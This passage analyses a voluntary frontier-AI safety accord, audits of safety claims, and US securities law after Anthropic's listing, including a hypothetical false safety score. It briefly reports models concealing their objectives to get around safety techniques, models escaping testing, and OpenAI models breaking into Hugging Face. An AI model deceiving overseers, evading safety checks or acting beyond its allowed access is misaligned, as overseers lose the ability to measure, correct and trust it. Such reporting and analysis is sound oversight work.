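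A fifth commitment could close most of this gap. Each company would keep records supporting every material safety claim it publishes. The auditor would trace a sample of the claims to those records and publish an opinion listing the claims it covered. The companies would also have to define "material" and set a deadline for corrections. Much of the expensive work would already be done, since an auditor assessing the controls needs many of the same logs. The companies could adopt the commitment at one of their regular meetings, without waiting for a law.

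### The case for a voluntary accord

If the companies meet the accord's December deadline, they will have outside auditors about three months after signing and a year before Illinois begins to require audits. Congress was unlikely to act sooner. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive".

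The accord may also be easier to correct. The first audit standard under Sarbanes-Oxley proved too expensive, and regulators took three years to replace it. The six companies can change their standards whenever they meet, though they can weaken them just as easily. A joint promise also reduces a careful company's fear of falling behind its rivals, at least among the six.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the self-regulatory framework "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves questions unanswered. Zuckerberg told reporters that the framework "is a start".

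### Self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, "almost like a constitution". It has no enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard" to have somebody come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex, but the agreement's third layer depends on outsiders doing exactly that. If his remark reflects how the administration sees the audits, the task force may consider it enough for the companies to hire an auditor.

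Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord does not address liability, and its effect on the race depends on whether the companies let their new teams slow them down. Duball cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. In company emails, executives called for faster testing. The accord's second layer requires companies to "empower" an internal team but does not give that team the right to stop a release.

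### What auditors want added

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from firms that hope to do the audits. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and sells accredited checks of AI systems. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

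Desai gives the example of a firm that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favorable report. The firm's objectivity is doubtful if it also helped design the controls, and customers may read the report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the biggest risks were outside the scope. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods, and an independent review of each assessor's quality. Assessors would also state in their reports what they left out.

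Schellman and A-LIGN, another audit firm, would profit from such rules, since accreditation requirements tend to exclude cheaper competitors. The summary of *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by A-LIGN employee Patrick Sullivan, openly argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from "being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. By early November, EY was advising boards on the accord in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

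The complaint is nevertheless sound. Auditors of Europe's largest platforms differed widely even under a single detailed law, and the accord is far less detailed.

Qualification rules could favor accounting firms over small groups such as METR, which know much more about testing models. Desai accepts that neither accounting experience nor model-testing experience is enough for every part of the job. The article cites, as a sign of progress, a joint offering from the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, and the AI Underwriting Company. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security and related controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. Desai also warns that smaller developers need checks they can afford.

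### Legal exposure from a voluntary promise

A voluntary commitment can lead to legal trouble even if it carries no penalty of its own. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making such commitments, and to confirm that they are consistent with what the companies tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, and with their duties under state and local law.

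The FTC's first case against Facebook was over the company's promises about privacy. An AI company could face a similar complaint if it announced an independent audit of its biosecurity controls but let the auditor see only a few of them. California could also argue that the announcement was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

It is uncertain whether the FTC would bring such a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, but Trump did not include the FTC when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. State attorneys general seem more likely to act. Congress may also ask questions, since Democrats won both houses in November. WilmerHale expects their new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas, and to examine how developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards.

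This exposure gives the accord some of the force it otherwise lacks, but it also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. Promising to "aim to hold" a board meeting is much safer legally than promising to "hold" one. The internal teams add to the legal risk because every weakness they write down could end up in a lawsuit or a congressional hearing. A company worried about this might tell its team to report problems by phone, which would leave the outside auditor with fewer records to examine.

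## What securities law requires when an AI developer sells shares to the public

The accord carries no penalty of its own. But since Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026, its executives have had to certify regular reports, and shareholders can sue if the company misleads them.

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement in June and published the document on October 26. Most of it is a prospectus, which describes the business and its risks for potential investors. On November 10, Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. Constantin (2026) reported a final price of $83 in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed the first day at just over $97.

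Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in June. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have sold shares to the public for years. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* named law firms working on an offering by OpenAI.

### What Anthropic told investors

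About 30% of Anthropic's 240,000-word IPO filing covers risks, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says insurers may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The alignment results in its future system cards may therefore be less reliable, even if every figure is copied correctly.

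The filing also covers a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and models that escaped testing, according to Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*. A week after publishing the filing, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" reach what its safety framework calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Reaching this point could trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A registration statement has to be accurate on the day it takes effect, so companies have a strong reason to add late news.

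Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down the danger in its warnings by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

Anthropic's filing could not yet contain much evidence about its financial controls. A newly listed company doesn't have to publish management's assessment of those controls until its second annual report, which for Anthropic will cover 2027. Companies usually warn investors earlier if they know of a material weakness. Press coverage doesn't make clear whether Anthropic disclosed one. Not disclosing one would be weak evidence that the controls work, because Section 404 did not yet require anyone to test them.

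### Prospectuses, regular reports and system cards

The same safety claim has different legal consequences depending on where the developer publishes it.

| Where the claim appears | Who signs | If the claim is an honest but material mistake | Who has a legal reason to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Senior executives and most directors | The company is liable to buyers | Directors and the banks selling the shares |
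| Annual or quarterly report | Chief executive and finance chief certify it | The SEC can act, but investors would struggle to win | The certifying executives |
| System card on a website | Nobody | Usually nothing under securities law | Nobody in particular |

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a false statement of material fact when it takes effect or leaves out a material fact needed to keep it from misleading. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company can be liable even if it acted carefully, but directors and the banks selling the shares have a defense if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. A bank that sells an AI developer's shares therefore has a reason to ask for the test logs behind a safety score in the prospectus.

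The SEC does not verify the accuracy of a prospectus for investors. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has judged the prospectus's accuracy and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

Opinions are harder to challenge under Section 11. A company that sincerely writes "we believe the risk is low" has not made a false statement merely because a disaster follows. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the opinion's basis. A developer might mislead investors this way if it called its risk low without checking every place where its models run.

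After the listing, the executives' Section 302 certifications cover "disclosure controls" as well as controls over financial reporting. Disclosure controls are the procedures for getting information the company must report to the people who write and approve its reports, in time for them to use it. They cover the whole report, including its description of risks. Managers must evaluate these controls every quarter and publish a conclusion, but no auditor has to give an opinion on them.

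The SEC has penalized companies for poor disclosure controls without alleging fraud. In 2019 First American, a title insurer, made public statements about a software flaw that had exposed customers' documents. Its security staff had found the flaw months earlier and had not fixed it, but nobody had told the executives responsible for the statements. First American paid $487,616 to settle the SEC's case in 2021. An AI developer could be in the same position if its testers knew that a model had failed a safety test but the executives responsible for its public statements did not.

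In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay much more, $100 million, in a case that did involve misleading investors. It had warned them that somebody might misuse its users' data when its staff already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. The SEC considered it misleading to present this as only a possibility. A developer runs the same risk if it warns that its models "could" escape a test when one already has, so Anthropic had a legal reason to describe its own incidents.

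These certificates ordinarily don't cover a system card on a website, unless the developer repeats its contents in a filing or formally makes it part of one. But the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits materially false statements made in connection with buying or selling securities, wherever they appear. In a 1998 case against the drug company Carter-Wallace, a federal appeals court held that the rule could cover advertisements in medical journals, since analysts might use such technical material to value the shares. The same reasoning seems to apply to a system card for an AI developer's main product.

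The investors in that case still lost, because they could not adequately allege that Carter-Wallace had known of the drug's dangers or been reckless about them. Someone who sues over a system card would also have to allege knowledge or recklessness, which protects a developer that honestly copied the wrong number. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over phrases such as "we take safety seriously", because such phrases are too vague for an investor to rely on. Precise claims are more useful to readers but carry more legal risk. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti.

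### A false score in an annual report

Suppose Alder's developer goes public at $80 a share and releases Alder a few months later. As before, the system card reports a score of 43%, below the danger threshold. But engineers retrained the model after the test, and the released version would have scored 81%. The annual report, published in February, repeats that Alder is below the threshold. In April the company discovers the mistake and suspends Alder, and its share price falls from $100 to $94.

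An investor who bought at $100 in March has lost $6 a share. To win under Rule 10b-5, the investor must prove that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The engineers knew they had retrained Alder, but nobody who wrote or approved the report knew this, so the lawsuit would probably fail.

The two executives truthfully certified that, to their knowledge, the report contained no materially false statement. They also certified that they had evaluated the disclosure controls, which the report described as effective. But the only link between the engineers and the people writing the report was a form signed by someone who hadn't heard about the retraining. The SEC could charge the company with inadequate disclosure controls and with filing a false report, and would not have to prove intent for either.

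The company's auditor would probably not have caught the error. Auditors must read the rest of an annual report for material conflicts with the accounts, but nothing in the accounts would conflict with a biology score.

If internal auditors had told the chief executive about the 81% in January, the certificate would be knowingly false, and the executive could face criminal charges under Section 906. Investors would also have a much stronger case. If they had bought 200 million shares at the inflated price and the false claim accounted for the whole fall in the share price, their losses would be $1.2 billion. A written warning to the right person is therefore very valuable, both as a control and as evidence.

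If the false score had been in the prospectus, investors could have sued under Section 11 without proving that anyone knew it was false. But Section 11 damages are generally the price paid, up to the offering price, minus what the shares are worth when the investor sues. If the offering price was $80 and the shares are now worth $94, investors would recover nothing. Buyers of Anthropic shares could not recover anything under this formula while the shares stayed above $83.

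A company could also be slow to correct a wrong safety score. Public companies must report certain events within four business days, including material cyberattacks and the discovery that investors can no longer rely on published accounts, but an error in a safety score is not one of those events. Stock exchange rules do require prompt disclosure of material news, though the company would first have to decide that the error was material to investors.

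### Risks that investors can ignore

In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh both its probability and its likely effect on the company. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that it would affect the investor's decision.

Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, its shares trade at $100, and a flaw in its model adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would cause $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is:

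0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion

Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so even if the disaster would bankrupt the company, their expected loss is:

0.0001 × $1.5 trillion = $150 million, or 1 cent per share

Few investors would change their minds over one cent, so a lawyer could reasonably advise that the flaw is immaterial, even though regulators and people living near a laboratory would want to know about it. Conversely, an inflated score on a coding test may endanger nobody but could be material if customers sign large contracts because of it.

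Investors care about safety failures once the company has to pay for them. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, expects the costs to come from lawsuits, regulation, security spending, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. Investors who own shares in most large companies have another reason to care, since a disaster caused by one company could damage the others. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, whose office helps manage the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause the listing until it had addressed safety and governance concerns. Anthropic went ahead with the listing less than a month after publishing its prospectus.

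Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that the prospectus treats harms to the public mainly as possible costs to Anthropic, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would explain, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty.

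Going public could make it harder to act on a safety concern. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the filing shows who can pause a release, and suggests that investors test whether those people could still do so after the company missed a revenue target. According to Anthropic's registration statement, a trust without a financial stake can generally elect most of the directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on other matters. These arrangements limit pressure from outside shareholders, but founders and employees who own shares still gain when a model sells well.

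State bans on false statements about catastrophic risk apply whether or not the statements matter to investors. The SEC could not easily adopt a similar rule, because its main job is to protect people who buy and sell securities.

### The SEC's plan for newly listed companies

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed requiring auditor attestation only from companies that have at least $2 billion in publicly held shares and have been filing reports for at least 60 months. A newly listed AI developer would be exempt for about five years, whatever its size.

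| | Current rules | SEC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first audit opinion on its financial controls | Early 2028 | About early 2032 |
| Executives' certificates on regular reports | From the first report | No change |

The current five-year exemption for new companies covers those with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion. Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Rijo, and did not tick the box for such companies on its registration form. The shares it sold in November were worth about 40 times the proposed $2 billion threshold.

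Supporters can point to the SEC's estimate that the 19% of companies still needing attestation would account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares. The change would spare many companies a large fixed cost while keeping the audits where investors have most of their money. Supporters can also cite research on the 2020 exemption for low-revenue companies, which found no increase in misstatements.

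The estimate predates the SpaceX and Anthropic listings, so it omits two very large companies that the rule would exempt. Cost is also a weak reason to exempt them. Even if attestation cost Anthropic $5 million a year, that would be less than 0.01% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Newly listed companies are also the most likely to have weak controls, judging by auditors' first opinions and restatement rates. A size limit without the 60-month condition would keep most of the savings for small companies without exempting the largest new listings.

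The SEC does not appear to have adopted the proposal yet. It could still do so before Anthropic's first attestation is due.

The proposal would have little direct effect on system cards, because attestation covers controls over the accounts. Neither version of the rule requires an auditor to check a virology score. But to give an opinion on financial controls, the auditor must also consider whether senior managers override procedures and whether staff can report bad news. Such problems could also affect safety claims, and under the proposal Anthropic might not have to let an auditor look for them until 2032.
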